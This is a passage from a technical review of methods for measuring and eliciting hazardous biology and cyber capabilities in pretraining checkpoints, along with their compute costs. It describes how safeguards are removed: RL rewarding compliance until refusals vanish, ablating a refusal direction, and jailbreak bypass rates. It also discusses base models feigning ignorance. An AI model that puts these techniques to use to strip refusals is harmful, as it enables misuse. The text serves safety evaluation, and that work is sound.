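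Both papers found that supervised fine-tuning can widen coverage where RL does not. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tried. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset by both methods and tested it on Minerva:

| Version | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported here | 63.24% |
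| After RL | 40.81% | 55.15% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 36.03% | 66.91% |

If a checkpoint succeeds after a short RL run on questions without worked solutions, the ability was probably already within its reach. Success after fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions is weaker evidence of that.

### RL when researchers control the pretraining data

The dispute is hard to settle with released models because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what they were trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the training data themselves. They trained 100-million-parameter models on arithmetic word problems and set the difficulty by the number of operations. Pretraining covered 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran GRPO on problems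 from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so guessing could not inflate pass@128.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, some of which the base model could solve within 128 attempts, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains reached 42%, and training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not reliably produce them.

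The improvement on the hardest problems counts as creation under Li and Liu's criterion, with a budget of 128 attempts. Yet the model had learned every operation in pretraining, and RL taught it to combine them in longer chains. Similarly, if a checkpoint can do each part of a cyberattack but never completes one, further training could teach it to combine the parts. Testing the parts separately would give safety testers an earlier warning than testing the whole attack.

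Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data used a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. These pretraining examples were all two-operation problems. RL then used problems from both settings with up to 20 operations. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the skill did not transfer to it after RL. At 1%, RL improved results even on 20-operation problems, with gains in pass@128 of up to 60%.

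The 1% figure may not apply to virology, because the experiment did not separate the share of the data from the amount. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, but a subject with a share of only 0.1% in a frontier run of 10 trillion tokens would have 10 billion. Results from a 100-million-parameter model trained only on arithmetic don't establish which quantity matters. It is safer to conclude that RL needs some relevant knowledge to build on, and that simple examples may be enough to provide it.

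Mid-training made RL more effective, as it did for OctoThinker's Llama models. With the same total compute, mid-training on problems with 11 to 14 operations and then running RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

### Practice at the kind of test

Training can also improve a score by giving the model practice at a type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A pretraining mixture with many multiple-choice exercises would be enough, even if the model never saw the test questions.

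Researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the gap disappeared.

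To check this explanation, the researchers used only older models and gave some of them practice at the test task. The practised models gained an advantage much like that of the newer models, and it vanished once all the older models had received the same further fine-tuning. On MMLU, the newer models' advantage also vanished when the researchers scored written-out answers instead of letters. Much of the apparent progress on MMLU therefore came from skill at multiple-choice questions rather than extra knowledge.

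Fine-tuning every checkpoint on the same data can make comparisons between them fairer, but it doesn't show how much of the final score comes from what the fine-tuning taught. The models trained three times on about 200 million tokens of mathematics data, so they could have learned a lot from it. But scores after fine-tuning still rose steadily with pretraining compute, so fine-tuning had not simply replaced what pretraining had provided.

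Fine-tuning also made abilities appear in weaker models, as Snell and colleagues found. The older models' MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as much.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) obtained similarly consistent rankings using RL without supervised training data. Those models had no worked solutions to copy, so the earlier disagreements more likely came from unfamiliarity with the task than from missing knowledge.

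### Control experiments

A tester can estimate how much a fine-tune taught by training several copies and changing one thing at a time. Suppose a four-option virology test gives these invented scores:

| Training before the test | Much earlier checkpoint | Latest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 31% |
| Format-only examples | 28% | 60% |
| 2,000 virology questions | 51% | 74% |

The format-only examples are everyday questions in the same layout, with no virology. Training on them raises the latest checkpoint's score by 29 points, so at least that much virology ability must already have been present. Training on the virology questions adds another 14 points, which could come from new knowledge or further elicitation. The earlier checkpoint gains almost nothing from learning the format but 23 points from the virology questions, so training on those questions can evidently add a good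 deal of knowledge to a model that has little.

An earlier checkpoint is a useful comparison because it has the same design but was pretrained on less data. A smaller model can serve the same purpose. If both models reach the same score after the same elicitation training, the data used in that training probably supplied most of the ability. If the later checkpoint scores higher, the result is harder to interpret. That checkpoint may already have had more of the ability, or its additional pretraining may have made it learn faster.

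Format-only training may still miss some of what a model knows. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed a set of facts through one pretraining run. Sentence completion began to work at 70,000 steps and multiple choice at 99,000, but multiple choice with negated questions took until 868,000. Even after a model could handle a format, it often failed to produce facts in that format that it had already produced in another. Knowledge may be partly tied to the form in which the model learned it, so a tester should try several formats before attributing the rest of a gain to teaching.

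Testing a fine-tuned model on types of task left out of its training guards against shortcuts. For example, a model might pass by noticing that the correct options in the training questions are longer. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) calls such a skill weakly relevant, because it works on the fine-tuning data but not on the task in general. A tester could train the model on questions about bacteria and test it on questions about viruses by different writers. Success would show that the model had not just memorised answers or learned the first writers' habits, but not whether it had the general skill before fine-tuning.

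The number of training examples needed is another clue. A score that jumps after 50 examples and then levels off suggests elicitation, while one that climbs slowly over 50,000 suggests teaching. But *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) warns that accuracy and loss curves do not cleanly separate the two, since performance can improve with more data in both cases. It proposes measuring the information the model absorbs. Before training on each example, the tester records −log₂ of the probability the model gives the correct answer, adds up these values, and subtracts the total the trained model would get on the same kind of data.

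On a four-option test, a model that guesses has a loss of 2 bits per answer. If the loss falls linearly to 0.2 bits during training, it averages 0.9 bits above its final value. This excess adds up to 45 bits if the fall takes 50 examples, and 900 bits if it takes 1,000. Forty-five bits might be enough to convey which format to use, but are very unlikely to be enough to teach a course's worth of virology. Totals in between are harder to judge, and a model that already understands a subject may need little information to learn something new in it.

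For RL, a tester can add a run whose rewards do not depend on correctness. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes improve even with such rewards. Such an improvement can't come from learning which answers are right, so the tester should subtract it before claiming that RL taught the subject.

### Does the distinction matter for risk?

For someone deciding how well to guard the weights, it may hardly matter whether a fine-tune revealed an ability or taught it, since a thief could run the same fine-tune. If 2,000 questions and a few hours of computing produce a dangerous model, the checkpoint needs protection either way. Excluding the result because the fine-tune taught part of the ability would understate the risk.

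Enough training could make almost any checkpoint pass almost any knowledge test. A billion tokens of virology papers would probably raise a virology score even if pretraining had already included the same papers. If testers counted every ability that unlimited training could produce, all checkpoints would look dangerous, and the test wouldn't help decide which ones to protect.

Stating a training budget avoids both mistakes. The budget should cover data as well as compute, because the compute can be trivial even when the data is hard to get. Training on 200 million tokens three times takes 0.006% of the compute of a 10-trillion-token pretraining run, but expert-written laboratory procedures may be very hard to obtain.

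The distinction matters more when a developer is estimating how much a stolen checkpoint would help an attacker. If the same fine-tuning brings the stolen checkpoint's score to 74% and a freely available model's to 72%, the training data is the main source of danger, and securing the checkpoint would prevent little harm. If the free model reaches only 45%, the checkpoint contributes something the attacker could not easily get elsewhere. The developer can make this comparison without first deciding whether fine-tuning elicited the ability or created it.

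## How are hazardous capabilities measured in a model that follows no instructions?

Evaluators measure hazardous capabilities with four main kinds of test. Recall tests consist of factual questions about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Long-answer tests require a detailed plan or an explanation of why a laboratory procedure failed. In agentic cyber tests, the model tries to break into a practice system using a command line. In studies of people, volunteers attempt a task with or without a model's help.

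| Kind of test | Usual design | Form for a base checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Multiple-choice questions, often with four options | Compare the probabilities of the letters and, separately, of the written-out answers |
| Long written answers | Open questions that a person or model grades against an expert's checklist | Begin a document that would normally contain the answer, after harmless solved examples |
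| Agentic cyber tasks | Capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must find a hidden string, and larger practice networks | Run the checkpoint in a text-completion scaffold such as ASAP |
| Studies of people | Random assignment to work with or without a model | None, unless researchers first turn the checkpoint into an assistant |

Recall tests need the least adaptation, because the checkpoint doesn't have to write anything. Tests that require long answers are harder to adapt, since a base model may drift to another subject after a paragraph. Studies in which volunteers use the model need one that answers their questions, so they always measure the checkpoint together with whatever post-training made it usable.

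### Models trained with and without hazardous documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few published hazard tests on models with no separate instruction tuning. The researchers pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens included extra instructional and specialised text, so the finished models resembled mid-trained checkpoints more than stable-phase ones. One model received all the data. For the others, the researchers removed documents containing several terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. The stricter of their filters removed 8.42% of the general documents and 9.36% of those in the last stage.

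The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about harmless biology related to bioweapons. The full test is seriously flawed because a program that always picked the longest answer would score 46%, and the researchers had trained the models only until they reached 50%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For a second version with written-out answers, they kept the 1,076 of the original questions that make sense without the options.

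The filtered models did no better than chance on written-out answers. They also scored below the unfiltered model on multiple choice, but their scores on general tests did not clearly decline. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects, which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as safeguards added after pretraining did.

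Fine-tuning can raise a model's hazard scores by revealing knowledge it already has or by teaching it something new, and one comparison helps to tell these apart. The researchers treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. This lowered its hazard scores, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the effect. Those articles were unrelated to the hazardous biology, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. The same fine-tuning did not raise the scores of the filtered models, which had far less knowledge to recover.

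The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the filtered models on them with and without the relevant abstract. With the abstract, the models did well. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, but no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

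A low recall score doesn't show that a checkpoint would be useless to someone who has the right papers or connects it to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a person could also search without the model, which limits how much the model would add. Their questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the results don't show whether a filtered model could combine information from dozens of papers, which may matter more to an attacker than recall.

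Running the test both with and without the abstract also helps a tester interpret a failure. If a checkpoint fails without the abstract but passes with it, it can handle the format, so missing knowledge is the more likely explanation. If it fails both ways, the format or length of the prompt may be the cause, and the recall score is weak evidence about what the checkpoint knows.

A rise in the recall score can also be misleading. When the researchers trained some filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at guessing answers on the test without giving them new knowledge.

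How well filtering resists fine-tuning may depend on the kind of model. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that filtering was effective and selective in protein models but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A developer that has filtered its data should still fine-tune a checkpoint before concluding that the model can't gain the capability.

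### Do base models refuse?

Base models refuse some harmful requests, although refusal is usually thought of as a product of post-training. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a research post on the forum LessWrong, tested three small base models on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

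Chatbot-written text in recent pretraining data may explain some of these refusals, but not all, because one of the three models, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained almost entirely on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and still refused about half of the harmful requests. Refusal is also a reasonable prediction of what an assistant would do. The rates depend heavily on the prompt. A commenter on the post found that another base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare question-and-answer layout and 100% after an introduction describing a helpful assistant.

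Rates in newer base models vary widely. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusals of 15% to 48%. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), base models refused 29.5% (Ministral), 47.5% (LLaMA) and 97.5% (Qwen) of 200 harmful requests. If r is the share of questions a model refuses and s is its success rate on the rest, then

expected score = (1 − r) × s

Suppose all three models would succeed on 40% of the questions if they tried. Refusals would lower their scores to about 28%, 21% and 1%. A tester who did not account for refusals would conclude that the third model had almost no ability.

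Explicit refusals are fairly easy to count, but LLaMA 1 often produced what the post calls an "incompetent refusal", a reply that claims not to understand the request or not to know how to do it. People often write such replies on the web. A program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot" may miss them, and a human grader may take them as honest reports of ignorance. A base model's claim of ignorance is a continuation of the text, and is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

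A tester can check for hidden refusals in several ways:

- Ask harmless questions of similar difficulty in the same layout. Good answers to these alongside claims of ignorance on hazardous ones suggest refusal, though filtered data could produce the same pattern.
- Measure the probability of a correct answer supplied by the tester. A high value alongside a written "I don't know" points to refusal.
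- Replace the conversation with a document, such as a textbook chapter, in which a refusal would be out of place.
- Fine-tune on examples without refusals, or suppress the part of the network that produces them.

Suppressing refusals doesn't always work. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that removing a single direction from the models' internal activity almost eliminated refusals in two of its base models but not in LLaMA 1. Another commenter, who had run hazard tests, reported that getting past a refusal with a prompt usually gave weaker answers than fine-tuning did. The commenter offered no data, but if this is right, a compliant answer can also understate what the model knows.

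Refusals may become more common in base checkpoints as developers build safety into pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added a small amount of text reflecting on safety to the pretraining data, which cut the success rate of completion-style attacks on its base models from 9.89% to as little as 1.01%. If such text, or ordinary instruction data, is added partway through a run, hazard scores could fall between two checkpoints even as the underlying ability rises.

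### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

The fullest published attempt to find the upper limit of a model's hazardous capability is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, the researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could do substantial post-training but could not build such a model from scratch. They started from a near-final checkpoint of the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, which had already been through extensive RL.

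A further RL stage rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests and brought refusals close to zero. The researchers then trained it separately in the two domains:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Training | RL with a web browser on public, internal and synthetic questions | RL with a command line and browser on 264 capture-the-flag challenges |
| Comparison models | OpenAI's o3 and three open-weight models | o3 |
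| Effect of training | Large gains on many tests, partly from ending refusals | Slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| Result against o3 | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others | No better on any test |

The value of removing refusals is clearest in the long-answer biology test, on which human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts. The fine-tuned version remained below the experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

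In cybersecurity, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the practice networks without hints. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused tools or abandoned promising approaches, and had little to do with its knowledge of security. Supervised fine-tuning and better ways of choosing among several attempts added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but probably not on a live system.

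These small gains are a poor guide to how much the same training would improve a base checkpoint. Before the experiment began, gpt-oss had already learned to use tools and reason at length, which is much of what post-training can add. A base checkpoint would start much lower and could gain far more.

The result isn't an upper limit for gpt-oss either. Wallace and colleagues note that they used small training sets and simple scaffolds, and did no further pretraining on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. They also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that had not been fine-tuned in this way, which probably understated those models' capabilities.

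OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it pretrained gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had not had this reduction. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who removed every document their filter flagged. Halving a large collection may leave most facts in many of the remaining documents.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but did not significantly advance the frontier. The cyber comparison is now out of date. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, could build complete exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes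 with the model's developer, but a US government centre separately rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A developer that judges a checkpoint against freely available models has to repeat the comparison as those models improve.

Several groups took up parts of OpenAI's approach in 2026. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study in which researchers found that removing safeguards from several capable open-weight models was cheap and fairly trivial. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of one checkpoint with different safeguards, including one with none. The comparison separates refusals from ability but doesn't measure what hazard-specific training would add. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. There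 is still no agreed way to run these tests, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

### Why results from mathematics and coding may not carry over

A program can check the answers to mathematics problems and capture-the-flag challenges, but not a plan for laboratory work. OpenAI had a language model grade long biology answers against expert checklists. This again creates the risk that a model trained on such grades would learn to satisfy the grader.

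Expert examples are also scarce. For one biology test, OpenAI asked specialists with doctorates to write out procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. They submitted more than 100, of which 52 passed the quality checks. The main comparison with human experts used one question from each of those 52 procedures. At a score near 50%, 52 questions give a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the test could easily miss a five-point improvement between checkpoints.

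OpenAI had too few training examples, so it used o3 to insert errors into existing procedures. Grading was easy because the position of each error was known. But finding a planted error is a narrower skill than working out why a real experiment failed, and a model trained this way may learn what o3's errors look like.

Cybersecurity has more usable data, though the coverage is uneven. OpenAI's training set included many cryptography puzzles but no real attacks on previously unknown flaws.

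### From written answers to laboratory work

Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are tacit, meaning that people learn them by practice and find them hard to put into words. A checkpoint can't demonstrate such skills in text, and a written test can't show whether the model would help a person learn them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to LLMs helps people with little laboratory experience do biology lab work. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, 153 volunteers attempted five tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

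Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 recorded steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that access to a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

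The trial is fairly good evidence that those models didn't give novices a very large benefit, but it can't rule out a moderate one. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved considerably since.

Written tests had suggested much more. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong:

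| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leading human experts, on portions of the test | 22% |
| Novices helped by models | 28% |
| Recent models alone | 55% to 61% |

These figures come from different studies, and the novices may have used weaker models. Still, people evidently fail to use much of what a model can do, because they have to ask the right question and recognise a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, volunteers who used models more heavily did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that some of the help they lacked was visual.

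A base checkpoint is even further from giving practical help, because someone first has to get it to answer questions. A high score on a virology test is a good reason to protect the weights, but it doesn't measure how many more people could complete the work with the model's help. Automation could bring practical help closer, since a user's lack of manual skill would matter less if machines did the handling. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow a model can carry out alone.

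### Securing the copies that testing creates

Fine-tuning a checkpoint to draw out hazardous capabilities produces a more dangerous model. A thief who took the original checkpoint would still need suitable data, a training method and perhaps expert advice to do the same, but one who took the fine-tuned model would need none of these, and that model no longer refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues kept their fine-tuned weights private and published only an outline of the training.

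Eighteen fine-tunes at each of two checkpoints would be enough to check that a result doesn't depend on one recipe or seed, but they would leave 36 dangerous models. Each needs at least as much protection as the original until the developer deletes it. The training questions, graders and successful transcripts also need protection, because they would let someone repeat the work on another model. Developers can reduce this risk by doing most of the tuning on harmless tasks that require similar skills, and using hazardous data only for the few checkpoints where the result could change a decision.

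## How do the methods compare on yield and cost?

One study reports scores on the same agent tasks for prompted base models, briefly fine-tuned models and fully post-trained models. Qin and colleagues ran base models in ASAP, their text-completion scaffold, then gave four of them the same supervised fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. They tested the fine-tuned models three times on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. The scores are pass@1.

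| Model | Prompted base model | After the fine-tune | Prompted score as a share of the fine-tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12% | 18.70% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 19.60% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 24.60% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 37.47% | 91% |

Prompting achieved about 90% of the fine-tuned score in the two stronger models but less than 40% in the two weaker ones. A tester therefore can't correct prompted scores by increasing them all by the same percentage.

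Extra prompted attempts matched the results of fine-tuning only in the stronger models. Qwen3.5-9B solved 38.81% of the problems at least once in four prompted attempts, and 37.60% in three attempts after fine-tuning. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 18.37% in four prompted attempts but 31.80% in three after fine-tuning. A tester who gave the weaker model only a few prompted attempts would have missed many problems that it could solve after a short fine-tune.

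### How far to trust these ratios

The 91% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B partly reflects a modest fine-tune, since Qin and colleagues wanted a fair comparison and not the highest possible score. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from NVIDIA, fine-tuned the same base model on 16.8 billion tokens and reached 61.2%. The prompted score of 34.23% looks very different depending on the comparison:

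| Comparison for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Score | Prompted score as a share |
|---|---|---|
| After the 70,000-example fine-tune | 37.47% | 91% |
| Released model, tested by Qin and colleagues | 49.40% | 69% |
| After the 16.8-billion-token fine-tune | 61.2% | 56% |
| Released model, publicly reported score | 69.2% | 49% |

The two scores for the released model differ by 20 points, although the weights are presumably the same. The test setup thus changed the score by more than the 15 points that Qin and colleagues found between the base and released models. For MiMo-V2.5, they found that the prompted base model scored 37.70%, about 51% of the released model's 74.00%.

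The scaffolds also differed within the study. The prompted base models started from three steps borrowed from another model, while the released models used the original SWE-agent scaffold. If removing the borrowed steps cut Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on all 500 problems by the same proportion as in the earlier 100-problem test, it would score about 25%, or 66% of the score after the short fine-tune. That estimate may be too harsh on the prompted base model, because a fine-tuned model has already learned the format that the steps demonstrate.

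Four models are too few to show that prompting misses less capability in stronger models. All four were also finished base models, and Qin and colleagues did not report fine-tuning the nine checkpoints from their own run. Fine-tuning those nine with the 70,000-example recipe would show whether the share of capability that prompting finds changes during training.

### Which behaviours were missing

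Qin and colleagues also compared what the base and released models did during their attempts. All figures are percentages.

| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Released | MiMo-V2.5, base | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a valid edit to the source code | 69.99 | 79.41 | 62.12 | 96.34 |
| Ran tests | 85.90 | 96.80 | 76.80 | 99.77 |
| Edited again after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
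| Formally submitted the work | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |

The base models usually tested their work but often failed to act on the result. After a failed test, they re-edited about half as often as the released models did. They also rarely submitted their changes, but unsubmitted changes still counted.

Dividing each success rate by the share of attempts with a valid edit roughly measures how often a valid edit led to success. This rate rose from 49% to 62% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and from 61% to 77% for MiMo-V2.5, a rise by a factor of about 1.27 for both models. MiMo-V2.5's overall success rate rose more because it also made valid edits about 1.55 times as often as before.

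For a cyberattack, a scaffold can easily collect an agent's work without a formal submission, but it is harder to supply the ability to diagnose a failed exploit and try a better one. A tester could check how much of that ability a prompt can draw out by adding a short hint after each failed test, much as ASAP does when a model repeats itself. If the hint raised the success rate substantially, that would suggest the base model could already revise its work but seldom started to.

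### When a direct test shows nothing

Yu and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified without borrowed steps. Five solved no tasks, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, whose released version scores 80.6%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base solved 20.2%, close to the 24% that Qin and colleagues found without opening steps. Yu and colleagues think Qwen's score is better explained by familiarity with agent formats than by superior coding ability.

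They then tested the base models from just before the point where a stronger model had solved the problem. To find this point, they replayed a successful trajectory, ran the project's tests on the code at different steps, and identified the first step at which the tests passed. The base model received everything before that step and had up to three steps to finish the task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 83.67% of the 98 cases from SWE-bench Verified. The weakest model in the study, Nemotron-3-Nano's base version, succeeded on 35.71%.

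The base model earned these scores by finishing work that another model had largely done, so they don't estimate what the base model could do alone. But they show that a model can score zero in an ordinary scaffold and still have much of the knowledge needed to write the fix. A thief could supply the missing tool skills with a short fine-tune. The same fine-tune that took Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to 61.2% took Nemotron-3-Super's base model from zero to 53.1%.

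A version that needs less compute measures only the probability that the base model gives to the decisive action. Across ten base models, this produced almost the same ranking as their released versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.964. Scores on HumanEval, the set of short programs, had a correlation of −0.394 with that ranking. The method still needs a successful trajectory from some model, which a tester won't have for an attack that no model has completed. The ten models also came from separate training runs, so the result does not show that the method can track small changes within one run.

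### The five methods side by side

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Relative cost | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Questions and a few solved examples | Very low | Knowledge and short skills | Abilities that the format hides, and most long tasks |
| Agent scaffold | The program around the model | Working environments and a grader | Low in compute, high in engineering | Multi-step work without chat training | Ability that poor recovery or a short context window hides |
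| Cooldown | The weights, using pretraining data | The training program's saved state and the original data | Medium to very high | Ability that unsettled weights obscure | Ability that needs practice with instructions or tools |
| Short supervised fine-tune | The weights, using example answers | Good examples and several recipes | Low for one run | Ability to answer or act in a usable format | Skills far from the examples |
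| Reinforcement learning | The weights, using scored attempts | A reliable grader and tasks the model sometimes solves | Low to high, depending on length | Rare successes, made frequent | Abilities that never appear in the sampled attempts |

The cost ratings cover compute only. For a hazardous subject, hiring experts to write examples or grade answers may cost more than the computers.

### The compute for a ten-trillion-token run

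Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and tests it at ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the last at the end of the run. Cooling each branch for 10% of the tokens seen so far would take

0.1 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 5.5 trillion tokens

Cooling down the ten branches adds 55% to the run's training tokens, or 45% if the last cooldown also produces the finished model. Cooling each branch for 50 billion tokens would add only 500 billion, or 5%, but would leave more of the noise in the later checkpoints.

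*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open model trained on 25 trillion tokens, estimates that monitoring such a run with four cooldowns would use about 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the pretraining compute. NVIDIA averaged recent checkpoints instead, which raised the mean score on 12 tests by 2 to 4 points during the stable phase.

The other methods can be compared by the number of operations they take. By a standard approximation, training on one token takes 6N operations and reading or writing one takes 2N, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. In reinforcement learning, a token typically takes 2N operations to write, 2N to score again and 6N to train on, or 10N in total.

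Writing takes far more time than its operation count implies, because the model produces one token after another and uses the chips inefficiently. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), writing answers took 81% to 87% of each step in the main reinforcement-learning stage. If it takes 85%, the remaining 8N operations take 15%, and

time per RL token = (8N / 0.15) / 6N ≈ 9 pretraining tokens

The number of attempts in a run is the questions per step, times the attempts per question, times the number of steps (*IsoCompute Playbook*, 2026). The estimates below assume 5,000 tokens per attempt. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports an average of about 3,700 for its larger model, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) allowed up to 14,000.

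The main cost of agent tests is the input tokens the model reads, because a scaffold usually sends the whole record back to the model at every step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of financial tasks, about 97% of the tokens were input. The estimate assumes that each attempt takes 30 steps and that the model reads an average of 30,000 tokens and writes 500 at each step.

| Work at each checkpoint | Assumptions | Cost for ten checkpoints, in pretraining tokens | Share of the run |
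|---|---|---|---|
| Question tests | 10,000 questions of 2,000 tokens | 0.07 billion | less than 0.001% |
| Short RL run | 20 steps, 32 questions, 16 attempts | 4.6 billion | 0.05% |
| Short fine-tune | 70,000 examples of 10,000 tokens, used twice | 14 billion | 0.14% |
| Agent test | 500 tasks, eight attempts | 17 billion | 0.17% |
| Large fine-tune | 16.8 billion tokens | 168 billion | 1.7% |
| Long RL run | 1,000 steps, 48 questions, 16 attempts | 346 billion | 3.5% |
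| Short cooldown | 50 billion tokens | 500 billion | 5% |
| Long cooldown | 10% of tokens so far | 5.5 trillion | 55% |

These estimates are rough and could easily be off by a factor of three. Storing the model's earlier calculations would remove most of the compute used for reading in the agent test. Longer RL attempts would increase RL compute proportionally. An RL run with as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would take as much compute at one checkpoint as pretraining on about 240 billion tokens, or 2.4 trillion tokens for all ten checkpoints.

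Measured compute use also varies widely. Reinforcement learning for *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 GPU-hours, about five times as much as all its other training stages combined, and failed attempts raised the total to 2,472. An initial stage of 150 steps took 11 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 33 for the larger. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), training a small agent took about 55 GPU-hours, while repeated sampling from all four models in the study took about eight.

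Costs differ for outside testers who pay a provider for each token. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists costs for one run of 50 software tasks with SWE-agent. DeepSeek V3 solved 24% for $12, o4-mini solved 54% for $259, and Claude Opus 4.1 also solved 54% for $1,790. *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes saving money by predicting an attempt's outcome and stopping it early. This largely preserved agents' success rates in its tests, but safety testers should use it cautiously because it might cut off the rare attempts that recover late.

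### Combining the methods

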